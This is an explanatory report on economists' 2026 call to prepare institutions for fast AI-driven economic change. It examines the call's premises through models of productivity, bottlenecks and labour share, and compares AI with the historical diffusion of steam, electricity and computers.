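# Preparing Policy and Institutions for Fast AI-Driven Economic Change: The Economists' Case Since 2025

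## What the economists proposed, and why

"We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy" is a three-paragraph appeal that a group of economists and AI researchers published on 13 July 2026. The signatories think artificial intelligence could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, within years instead of decades, and that governments, companies and economists should prepare before anyone can be sure this will happen. The appeal followed about two years of work, most of it in 2025, when the same circle of economists wrote a research agenda, held a conference and published a collection of essays.

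The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that such AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster. They name large-scale job losses as a risk and a big rise in living standards as an opportunity. They argue that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people and benefiting society. They do not name a specific tax, benefit or agency.

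Four economists organised the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab; Ajay Agrawal, who teaches at the University of Toronto; Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia professor on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. The press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reports that more than 200 people had signed by the day of publication, including sixteen Nobel laureates. A Reuters report from the same day, BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026), puts the number of laureates at fifteen, but the lab's figure is safer because the lab released the statement. Two days later the list was approaching 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

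The signatories come from across the political spectrum. They include Paul Krugman, whom Axios places on the left, and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen, whom it places on the right. Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo, who have both held office in Washington, also signed, as did the technology investors Reid Hoffman and Eric Schmidt. The Decoder also lists Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke, three more Nobel laureates in economics.

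### Where the argument came from

The organisers had been making the case for some time. In September 2024, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) listed eight problems that very capable AI would pose for economic policy, from inequality and education to antitrust and global governance. A draft of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), which grew partly out of a workshop at Asilomar in California, followed two months later. "Transformative AI" here means AI able to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, though authors set different thresholds.

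Most of the later argument is already in that draft. The three economists thought that institutions, skills and economic models were falling behind the technology. They expected the social changes to come slowly at first and then suddenly, as exponential processes tend to. Research begun only after the technology was finished could therefore come too late to reduce the harm or gain the full benefit. Part of their evidence for urgency came from Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts. In 2020 its median forecaster expected a general AI system, one able to outperform most people on a broad range of tasks, in 2062. By 2022 the median date was 2042, and by late 2024 it was 2032. A thirty-year change in four years shows that opinion shifted quickly and had been weakly grounded to begin with.

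The finished version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), sets out nine "Grand Challenges": economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength against other states), information flows, safety risks, human well-being and transition dynamics. In the 2024 draft, the transition was a theme across the other eight subjects. It is now a separate challenge, and the one closest to the later call for preparation. The agenda mostly leaves its questions about the transition open. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer who summarised the agenda at length, reproduces them: how societies can prepare for a crisis such as sudden mass unemployment, what happens when the technology moves faster than the things it depends on, and whether retraining subsidies or adaptive regulation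 could make the change less costly.

In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation of academic economists, held a conference at Stanford on the economics of transformative AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recall in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that Brynjolfsson opened by asking everyone to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists, and work out what follows for their own field. One way he described such AI was as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It means millions of systems that match or exceed the best human minds in nearly every field of thought, each working ten to a hundred times faster.

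The resulting volume contains sixteen papers on quite different questions. Pascual Restrepo derives a long run in which workers' share of national income approaches zero, even though people still do some of the work. Benjamin Jones argues that even with unlimited intelligence, physical experiments, regulatory approval and the pace at which people adopt new things would hold research back. Charles Jones calculates how much a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. His optimum is probably above 1 percent of gross domestic product a year, with baseline estimates around 16 percent.

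Every author assumed that AI would become that capable, so these papers are evidence about what would happen if it did, not evidence that it will. Benjamin Jones found reasons for a slower transformation even on this generous assumption.

The NBER does not let its authors recommend policies, so the volume officially offers only frameworks for thinking about policy. The editors, Agrawal and colleagues, apply this rule a little loosely, since their introduction credits the taxation chapter by Korinek and Lee Lockwood with "concrete policy solutions". Still, it would be unfair to cite the book as sixteen teams of economists calling for a policy programme.

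Explicit recommendations came three months later in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025), published on 11 December. The series is named after the Federalist Papers, the essays that argued for the American constitution. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek edited the volume with Daniel Susskind and Alex Pentland. In their introduction, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), they complain that the economic consequences of AI get "comparatively little attention" relative to the money going into the technology. They point out that the whole Apollo programme cost about $180 billion in today's money, roughly what American private investors put into AI in a single year.

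The editors asked all the contributors to say how institutions, norms or policies should change. Several had also written for the NBER book: Korinek and Lockwood on public finance, Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton on market power, Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet on the quality of information, and Betsey Stevenson on meaning and work. They presented their analysis in that book and their advice in this one. Some of the 21 essays are by people with no background in economics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

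### Five premises and a conclusion

The organisers never printed their argument as a list. Put together from the statement and the texts behind it, it has five premises, each with a short name here:

1. Power: AI may become far more capable within ten years.
2. Size: the economic effect could exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.
3. Speed: the effect could take years, not decades.
4. Lag: institutions adapt slowly.
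5. Timing: preparing late costs more than preparing early.

The conclusion is that governments, companies and researchers should start building policies and institutions now, while the first three premises are still uncertain.

The statement itself covers power, size and speed, but it doesn't explicitly include the lag of institutions behind technology. That point comes from earlier work, such as the introduction to the NBER volume, where Agrawal and colleagues write that "our institutions and policies evolve slowly" while the technology advances rapidly. The statement's only reference to timing is the word "now". Korinek gave the reasoning in a comment for the press release: "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

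Four of the five premises are empirical. Power, size and speed are forecasts, which the signatories hedge with "may" and "could". Lag is the easiest to examine today, because there is a long record of how governments, schools and firms responded to earlier technologies. The fifth premise, timing, is a judgement about risk. It depends partly on facts, such as how much damage a hasty or a late programme would do, but it also involves weighing the risk of building institutions for a transformation that never comes against the risk of meeting a transformation without them. How bad each mistake would be depends partly on values and partly on how far one trusts governments to build the right thing in advance. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution does not trust them to do so, and Axios quotes his objection that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing".

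So a person can accept the conclusion while thinking the transformation unlikely. Suppose someone gives power even odds, then gives size even odds if power holds, and speed even odds if both hold. The chance of all three together is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. That may be high enough to justify preparing, since households insure against fires on far longer odds. Whether it is depends on timing, on what preparation costs and on what it would save. Agrawal and colleagues set a lower bar when they justify studying a "non-zero probability scenario". That is reason enough to hold a conference, but not to spend money on new public institutions, because almost anything has a probability above zero.

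### The economic terms

A general-purpose technology is one with uses across most of the economy, such as steam power or electricity. Those who compare AI to the Industrial Revolution assume that AI is at least a general-purpose technology. Diffusion is the spread of an invention into actual use by firms and households, and it can take a very long time. According to the IMF's *Adopt—but also adapt* (2018), James Watt was selling a fairly efficient steam engine in 1774, but the first commercially successful steam locomotive did not appear until 1812.

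Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate its growth by subtraction. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, take the growth of output per hour worked and subtract the parts explained by better-qualified workers and by more equipment for each worker. The remainder is the growth of total factor productivity. For example, if output per hour rises by 2 percent in a year, and better qualifications explain 0.3 percentage points of that and extra equipment 0.8, then total factor productivity grows by 0.9 percent. Errors in the other figures therefore end up in the remainder. The 2025 research agenda nevertheless defines AI as transformative if it raises this growth rate to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger reports.

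The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers, and the rest goes mainly to the owners of capital. Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. If an economy doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share drops from 60 to 40 percent, workers' total income rises from 60 to 80 and capital owners' income rises from 40 to 120. Much of the worry about AI concerns this kind of outcome and the harsher one in which pay falls. Social insurance is vulnerable in both cases because, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in 2024, existing safety nets were designed on the assumption that work is people's most important source of income.

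Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine now does the work, whether or not other jobs appear. Employment can stay high despite large displacement if people find new work quickly. In the past, new kinds of work have generally appeared as old ones disappeared, though the two have not always balanced. This report uses "job scarcity" to mean a lasting shortage of paid work across the whole economy, which is a different and much more serious problem.

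### Many measures, no common programme

Some of the proposals would improve measurement, including statistics that could trigger help automatically. Others would provide insurance for displaced workers or cash payments to everyone. In *Resilient by Design*, the labour economist Ioana Marinescu combines insurance for temporary disruption with a small universal payment that could grow if jobs became permanently scarce. Nicolas Berggruen and Nathan Gardels would give every person an ownership stake in productive assets. Korinek and Lockwood study how to tax an economy in which wages no longer supply most of the revenue. Acemoglu's priority is steering, meaning incentives or rules that favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them. Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* summarises other kinds of proposals, such as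 Agrawal and Joshua Gans's suggestion of regulatory holidays, during which organisations could adapt to AI under lighter rules.

The signatories agree on urgency but not on a programme, and the statement doesn't propose one. Axios's view is that the organisers won such broad support by keeping the text "tight and vague". Acemoglu wrote on the social network X that AI needs redirecting because its current focus amounts to an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, while Agrawal wants to give firms more room to reorganise around AI. Both men can sign a sentence about guardrails and institutions, but they would probably disagree over a bill. The sixteen laureates' signatures therefore support the claim that the problem is serious and pressing, but not any particular tax or benefit.

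Some of the people behind the argument also have ties to the companies that build AI. Korinek heads Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, according to UVA Darden (2026), the business school where he holds his chair. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, Fortune (2026) reported. In April 2025, Anthropic set up a council of outside economists to advise it on AI's economic effects (Anthropic, 2025), and Verdict lists Korinek, Cowen and Marinescu among its members. In his disclosures to the NBER, Agrawal reports shares in several technology companies and seats on two company boards; Brynjolfsson reports that industry partly funds his lab. Microsoft is one of two funders of the NBER initiative behind the conference.

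These ties are public, and they create competing interests. A company that sells AI gains when people believe AI will be enormously powerful, but it could lose from a tax on AI or from rules about which products to build. The ties matter most for the power premise, where the organisers rely on forecasts from the heads of AI companies. The Digitalist editors, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, who estimated in 2025 that powerful AI was "two to three years away". The claim about lag rests on the history of governments and firms, so who employs the economist makes little difference to it.

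## Transformative AI and the size of its effects

The premises of power and size both rely on the term "transformative AI", which some authors define by its economic effects and others by its capabilities. Readers therefore learn little from a forecast that transformative AI will arrive by some date unless its author explains which kind of definition it uses.

### Three definitions

The research agenda's test is growth of total factor productivity at three to five times its historical average, so the threshold depends on which average one uses. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that American productivity would grow by 1 percent a year without AI, which puts the threshold at 3 to 5 percent. At 1 percent a year productivity doubles in about 70 years, at 3 percent in 23, and at 5 percent in 14. The definition, as Wladawsky-Berger quotes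 it, doesn't say how long the faster growth has to last, though the three economists can hardly have meant a single boom year. It also matters little whether AI raises growth by bringing new products, making thinking cheap relative to other inputs to production, or leading firms to organise themselves differently.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, instead define transformative AI by what machines can do: "essentially all economically valuable work", explicitly including physical work done by robots. This doesn't quite agree with OpenAI's mission statement, although they write that it does, because OpenAI speaks of systems that outperform people at *most* economically valuable work. Automating the work that remains after "most" can be worth more than automating everything before it, as the calculations on bottlenecks will show.

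Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the "country of geniuses" that the NBER paper had to take as given. Each system can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, although it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. Such a system could design a house, but people would have to lay the bricks unless suitable robots already existed, which is enough to keep it from meeting Korinek and Lockwood's definition.

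These tests can classify the same economy very differently. In a 2030 scenario that Korinek and colleagues call "extreme", productivity grows by 7.3 percent a year, more than seven times the rate without AI, which easily meets the agenda's test. But AI does only 30 percent of the economy's tasks, all of them cognitive, because the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics. By Korinek and Lockwood's definition, this economy doesn't have transformative AI. (Korinek is a co-author of all three texts.) Conversely, Amodei's geniuses in a data centre could exist for some time while national productivity barely changed, if laboratories, regulators and customers carried on at their old pace.

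The 2024 draft of the agenda by Brynjolfsson and colleagues mentions a much stricter growth test, which requires output to grow by at least 30 percent a year, about ten times the average rate of the industrial age. The extreme scenario reaches only 15.4 percent. Rates near 30 percent come from assuming that machines do all the work. In that case, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), output could eventually grow about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown by 20 to 30 percent a year.

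Another popular approach is to count automated tasks, but the 2024 draft gives a good reason to distrust it. Machines have probably taken over more than 80 percent of the tasks people did in 1800, and people took up new tasks as the technology changed.

### What AI can do in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than most tests to measuring how much paid work AI can do. It tests AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which evaluators find the AI's result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, while its Claude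 Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

That is a very large change in thirteen months, and it was measured on whole projects instead of exam questions. But the best of these models still falls short of a professional on almost six projects in ten. A system that met Amodei's description would outdo the most capable people at anything done on a computer, so it should pass nearly all of these projects. His powerful AI has therefore not arrived, at least among the models in Anthropic's comparison. He had written that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Korinek and Lockwood's definition is further off still, because it also includes physical work, such as repairing roofs, which remote freelance projects don't test.

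Most forecasters underestimated this pace. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most but also underestimated progress. He had predicted that the best model would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September.

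The result for company heads matters because the power premise relies on their forecasts. Over these eighteen months, their forecasts were more accurate than those of people with no commercial stake in AI. But eighteen months is a short record, and progress was very fast during that period, which favored whoever was most optimistic at the start.

The power premise is only that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. That is hard to rule out after a year in which the best score on real freelance projects rose from one in forty to two in five. The premise about the size of AI's effects needs a separate argument. A hundred billion dollars is only about a third of 1 percent of annual American output, and the two companies also sell abroad.

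### How a bottleneck limits output

Economists who model AI usually describe the economy as many tasks. Output depends on how much of each task gets done and on how easily more of one can make up for less of another. They call that ease the elasticity of substitution. When it is below 1, the tasks are complements, and doing much more of one adds little to output if the others don't increase.

Suppose an economy produces only houses, and that design and construction have equal weight. Let *a* be the amount of design and *b* the amount of construction, both measured relative to today. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is

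Y = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Today *a* and *b* are both 1, so Y is 1. If AI multiplies design by ten while construction stays the same, output becomes 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. If AI makes design unlimited, the term 0.5/a disappears and output becomes 1 / 0.5, or 2. Unlimited intelligence in half the economy therefore only doubles output, and a tenfold improvement delivers about four-fifths of that gain. Construction is the bottleneck, a task that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits total output.

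The ceiling rises steeply as AI covers more of the work. If the automated tasks carry 90 percent of the weight, the ceiling is 1 / 0.1, a tenfold rise. At 99 percent, it is a hundredfold rise. Claiming that AI can do "most" economically valuable work therefore implies a much lower ceiling than claiming it can do "essentially all" of it.

These ceilings exist only if the elasticity is below 1. If AI multiplies design by a hundred in the two-task economy, output roughly doubles at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 2, where extra design can largely stand in for missing construction, output rises about thirtyfold, and it would keep rising without limit as design grew. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, so economists don't know the elasticity precisely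 enough to say whether there is a ceiling.

The example also keeps construction fixed, which is too pessimistic if designers can become builders. If construction needs only labour, and every designer moves over and works as well as the existing builders, construction doubles and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. With 90 percent of the weight automated, the same movement would raise it from 10 to 100. Real workers can't switch so easily, and Korinek and colleagues build this difficulty into their model. They give the example of a software engineer trying to become an electrician.

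### Can research escape the bottleneck?

AI could get around these bottlenecks by speeding up invention, including the invention of machines that remove them. But Benjamin Jones argues in his NBER paper that research has bottlenecks too. Agrawal and colleagues highlight his finding that broad coverage of research tasks matters more than extreme intelligence at a few of them. Under the house-building formula, for example, an AI with unlimited ability at half the tasks at most doubles output, while an AI that triples performance on 90 percent of them multiplies it by 2.5.

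Amodei accepts much of this. The limits he lists include the fixed speed of biological processes in cells and animals, missing data, and rules about clinical trials. He notes that particle physicists are already very clever and still can't choose between their theories without more data from accelerators. But he thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around many of these limits, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He also believes that more talented researchers could make the major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast as now. He cites the gene-editing tool CRISPR as evidence. Biologists had known of the underlying bacterial mechanism since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. More intelligence might have shortened that delay, but the example doesn't show how common such delays are.

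The disagreement is therefore about how quickly the bottlenecks ease, and the models make opposite assumptions about this. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI makes the economy, and with it the research budget, about a third larger by 2030, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. This is because physical tasks still hold research back and each new idea is harder to find than the last. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. Korinek and colleagues say their result is probably a lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. A separate 2026 paper by Korinek, Tom Davidson and others includes such feedback, and its model can produce explosive growth.

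*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, an earlier review of growth models by Philip Trammell and Korinek, emphasizes automating production more than automating research. If machines could do all the work of making things, including more machines, growth would rise dramatically. Automating research would speed up this rise but might not be enough to cause it.

### Saturation, or an economy that outgrows people

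*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), by the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, applies the bottleneck formula to an economy with two complementary sectors. AI can expand at the pace of computing in the intelligence sector but not in the physical sector. More intelligence makes better use of the available trucks, buildings and workers, but each further increase adds less, and output levels off even if AI grows without limit. Wages need not keep rising until output levels off. At first, automation raises wages by making the economy richer. Later, displaced workers crowd into physical jobs, and in the baseline version of the model wages start to fall once AI has taken over roughly a third of the intelligence tasks.

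One objection is that good enough AI would give us robots good enough to do physical work. If so, the physical sector would shrink to whatever robots cannot do, and output would still saturate, but at a much higher level. The ceiling in this model depends on how much work cannot be automated, and calling that work "physical" is a guess about what machines will be unable to do.

In an NBER paper on the very long run, Pascual Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do all the work that growth depends on. He calls this work essential, because it has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Other work is accessory, meaning it can stay at a fixed amount without limiting growth. Growing food and generating power are plausible examples of essential work, and live theatre of accessory work. With enough computing power, machines do all the essential work. People may keep some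 accessory jobs, but their pay tends towards the cost of the computing that could replace them.

The labour share then falls because computing grows while the amount of human work doesn't. If all human work is worth 100 units of computing, it makes up a tenth of an economy with 1,000 units in total, but only a thousandth of one with 100,000, even though nobody is working less. This would be awkward for governments that tax wages, but it wouldn't by itself make workers poorer than they are today.

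Restrepo could agree with Kording and Marinescu on nearly every equation and still describe an opposite future, because he assumes that machines can take over every task that growth depends on. No experiment available today can test that assumption. Evidence about robots in ordinary houses and building sites would come closest, and the Remote Labor Index provides no such evidence.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so small

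Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) is the usual reference for people who expect AI to have small economic effects. He estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total over ten years.

- **How many tasks.** About 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, and firms will find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those within the decade. That makes 4.6 percent of all tasks.
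- **How much each one saves.** AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by about 27 percent. Labour is only a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent. Acemoglu lowers this to 0.53 percent because he expects AI to do less well on tasks with no clear measure of success.

The method is sound within its limits. It rests on Hulten's theorem, under which an economy's productivity gain is roughly the sum of the cost savings on each task, weighted by the task's share of spending. Korinek and colleagues also use it, so their three scenarios for 2030 are easy to compare with his estimate.

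| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Total factor productivity, above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP, above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

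The modest scenario reaches almost exactly Acemoglu's productivity figure, but by 2030 rather than over a full decade. The extreme scenario uses the same theorem and gives a gain nearly twenty times as large, mostly because seven and a half times as many tasks are done with AI and partly because the gain on each task is larger. The estimates can differ this much without either side making a mistake in its economics. GDP rises by more than productivity in every column because AI makes investment more profitable and firms add capital. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

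Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. In August 2026 they asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and entering the median answers into the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario. This is interesting as a measure of public opinion, but it is a weak forecast because the public did so badly in Todd's scoring.

Acemoglu's inputs look low today. The 23 percent figure comes from a study of computer vision, not the language models behind most of the current excitement. The cost savings come from early experiments in which AI helped people with part of their work in writing and customer support. Agents that complete two in five freelance projects to a professional standard could save more, but only if firms want those projects done and find them worth paying for.

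Other critics object to what Acemoglu left out. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, an essay that DeLong (2026) republished, the economics writer Noah Smith complains that Acemoglu got his result by "arbitrarily assuming away parts of his own model". The complaint has some merit, because Acemoglu's framework has room for AI that creates new tasks for people and for AI that improves work machines already do, and his headline number counts neither. But "arbitrarily" is harsh, since he gives reasons for leaving them out. He also worries that some new uses of AI, such as manipulation, could raise measured output while making people worse off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) makes a related point in his favor, that cost savings are not the same as gains in welfare.

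Hulten's theorem is strictly valid only for small changes, but this does not appear to be what keeps Acemoglu's estimate low. In the substantial scenario, the theorem gives a gain of 3.2 percent, slightly above the exact solution of 2.9 percent. The ten-year limit matters more. *Making AI Inevitable* points out that Acemoglu chose it deliberately and was sceptical of any longer forecast about AI's effect on research. His estimate is of what AI would do if it stayed roughly as capable as it was when he wrote and firms adopted it slowly. It is a good argument against expecting a boom from the chatbots of 2023, but it has little bearing on the size premise, which supposes that AI becomes far more powerful first. This helps to explain how Acemoglu could sign the statement without taking anything back.

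### Larger than which revolution?

According to the July 2026 statement, the transformation could be "larger than the Industrial Revolution". Brad DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, finds the comparison misleading. In his comments on Smith's essay, he writes that he might well have signed the statement if asked, but would have complained about this phrase. He argues that the changes between 1775 and 1875 were not that large compared with what came afterwards, and that they stand out because they came first, though upheavals of the same kind have happened "again and again" since.

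The share of the economy that AI would have to automate to match the Industrial Revolution depends on the period used for comparison. Korinek writes in a December 2024 research summary that living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. Under the bottleneck formula with no movement of workers, AI would have to automate 95 percent of the economy by weight to match that whole rise. If the comparison covers only the first century, and income per person no more than doubled in that time, automating half would be enough. In Korinek and Donghyun Suh's simulations of transformative AI, output grows more than tenfold in twenty years, which is well above the growth of the first century but below the full twentyfold rise.

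The extreme scenario for 2030 has the same problem. Korinek and colleagues say that its consequences go "well beyond any event in history", which is right for the rate of growth. But the total gain is 32 percent of GDP, far less than steam, electricity and everything after them eventually added. The signatories could have settled the question by naming a figure and a date, but fewer people would probably have signed.

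## Speed compared with steam, electricity and computers

The signatories say the transformation would unfold "over a vastly shorter time frame" than the Industrial Revolution, but they give no date. Korinek was more definite in the press release from Stanford Digital Economy Lab, saying that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt and that "AI may give us only a few years". Economic historians have measured those earlier periods fairly well, but the figure for AI is a forecast.

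How fast a technology moves depends on which stage is measured. Someone has to invent a machine that works. Firms and households then have to buy it, and firms usually have to reorganize their work before they benefit much. National productivity and wage figures move only after that. These stages overlap but proceed at different speeds, and much of the disagreement about AI's speed comes from people measuring different stages. New models can appear every few months in the same year that productivity growth is weak.

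### Steam waited for a better engine

Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In 1800, British steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower, compared with 120,000 from water. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) shows that steam matched water only in 1830, when engines were still only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services hardly used it.

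The effect on productivity came later still. Crafts estimates that steam, including the railways, added 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. The contribution rose to 0.20 between 1830 and 1850 and peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870. He puts the lag between Watt's engine and the effect on productivity at about 80 years. Wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

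Much of the delay came from the engine. In a Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. By 1870 it cost £8. Watt's engine worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines burned far less, but they needed better boilers, and textile mills had no economical one until the Lancashire boiler of the early 1840s. Before then, an owner with a good river was often right to keep the water wheel.

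So the lag is 80 years if counted from 1769, but ten or twenty if counted from the Lancashire boiler. Railways also spread quickly once they worked. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital in British railways equalled 30 percent of a year's GDP. Railways supplied about two-thirds of steam's contribution at its peak.

AI has the same ambiguity. It is already a slow technology if we count from the first neural networks of the 1950s, but it is four years old if we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

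### Electricity waited for new factories

The light bulb dates from 1879, and the first central power stations in the United States opened soon after. Yet at the turn of the century only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied under 5 percent of the mechanical drive in factories. *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* takes these figures from a 1990 article by the economist Paul David on the dynamo and the computer. Electricity had overtaken steam in factories by 1920, and by 1929 it supplied 78 percent of the capacity for driving machinery. That was 45 years after the first factory installed an electric motor. Devine (1983) nevertheless considers the shift perhaps the most rapid and complete energy transition ever.

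Electric motors worked long before factories benefited much from them. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shafts down to the machines, so the machines had to stand wherever the shafts ran. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large motor and left everything else in place, which saved some coal but changed little. The larger gain came from giving machines their own motors, because managers could then arrange them in the order of the work, though owners often needed a different building to do this.

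American manufacturing productivity finally surged after the First World War. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes this to a new kind of factory organised around electric power, which needed less fixed capital and raised output per worker. Productivity growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen main branches of manufacturing. The exception was transport equipment, whose previous decade had been extraordinary. Across manufacturing, total factor productivity growth rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. David had found that, across industries, this acceleration was correlated with the installation of smaller electric motors. Thriving industries could also afford more motors, so the correlation alone doesn't show which came first, but the breadth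 of the surge favours his explanation.

### Computers were faster than their reputation

Robert Solow, a pioneer of growth economics, joked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists have since called this the Solow paradox, and people who expect AI's economic benefits to arrive slowly often cite it.

Crafts's figures make Solow's joke look a little unfair. Between 1974 and 1990, computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth in output per hour. Total growth was 1.36 percent a year, so this equipment supplied half of it at a time when Solow couldn't see its effect. Its contribution rose to 0.87 points in 1991–95 and 1.79 in 1996–2001. Steam's contribution never exceeded 0.38 points. Part of the difference comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for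 quality, but removing that adjustment would lower the 0.68 by only about 0.2 points. Crafts suggests in a companion paper, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, that the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers sooner.

A technology can raise productivity a lot while national productivity growth is weak, if growth slows elsewhere in the economy. The absence of an AI boom in the statistics is therefore weaker evidence against AI's effect on productivity than it first appears.

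Early figures can also mislead because of what Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes 100 units a year. For one year, the firm moves ten employees from production to redesigning the work around a new technology. Statisticians don't count the redesign as output, so they record 90 units from 100 employees, a 10 percent fall in productivity. The next year everyone goes back to production and the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity jumps by 28 percent, although the firm makes only 15 percent more than it did before the redesign. When many firms do this, measured productivity across the economy dips and then climbs, like a J.

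Optimists can use the J-curve to explain away any bad year as the result of investment. To support that explanation, an economist has to measure the spending on redesign and training and show that it is large enough to account for the dip.

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (US) | Computers (US) | AI (mainly US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Watt's patent, 1769 | Central power stations, early 1880s | First commercial computers, early 1950s | ChatGPT, 2022 |
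| Adoption | Level with water power in 1830 | Ahead of steam in factories by 1920 | 3.3% of business income went to this equipment in 1974–90, 6.3% in 1996–2001 | Over half of adults by 2025, but a much smaller part of their work |
| Reorganisation | Factories, then larger steam-powered plants after 1860 | New factory layouts after the First World War | Office work, mainly in the 1980s and 1990s | At an early stage |
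| Largest measured effect | 1850–70 | 1919–29 | 1996–2001 | Too early to tell |

Korinek is right that the lags lasted decades, but they don't show a clear trend that would suggest a shorter lag for AI. The lag fell from 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity, but it was about 45 years for computers, counting from the first commercial machines to the boom of the late 1990s. Counting from the microprocessor of 1971 instead gives a shorter lag.

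### Many users, much less work

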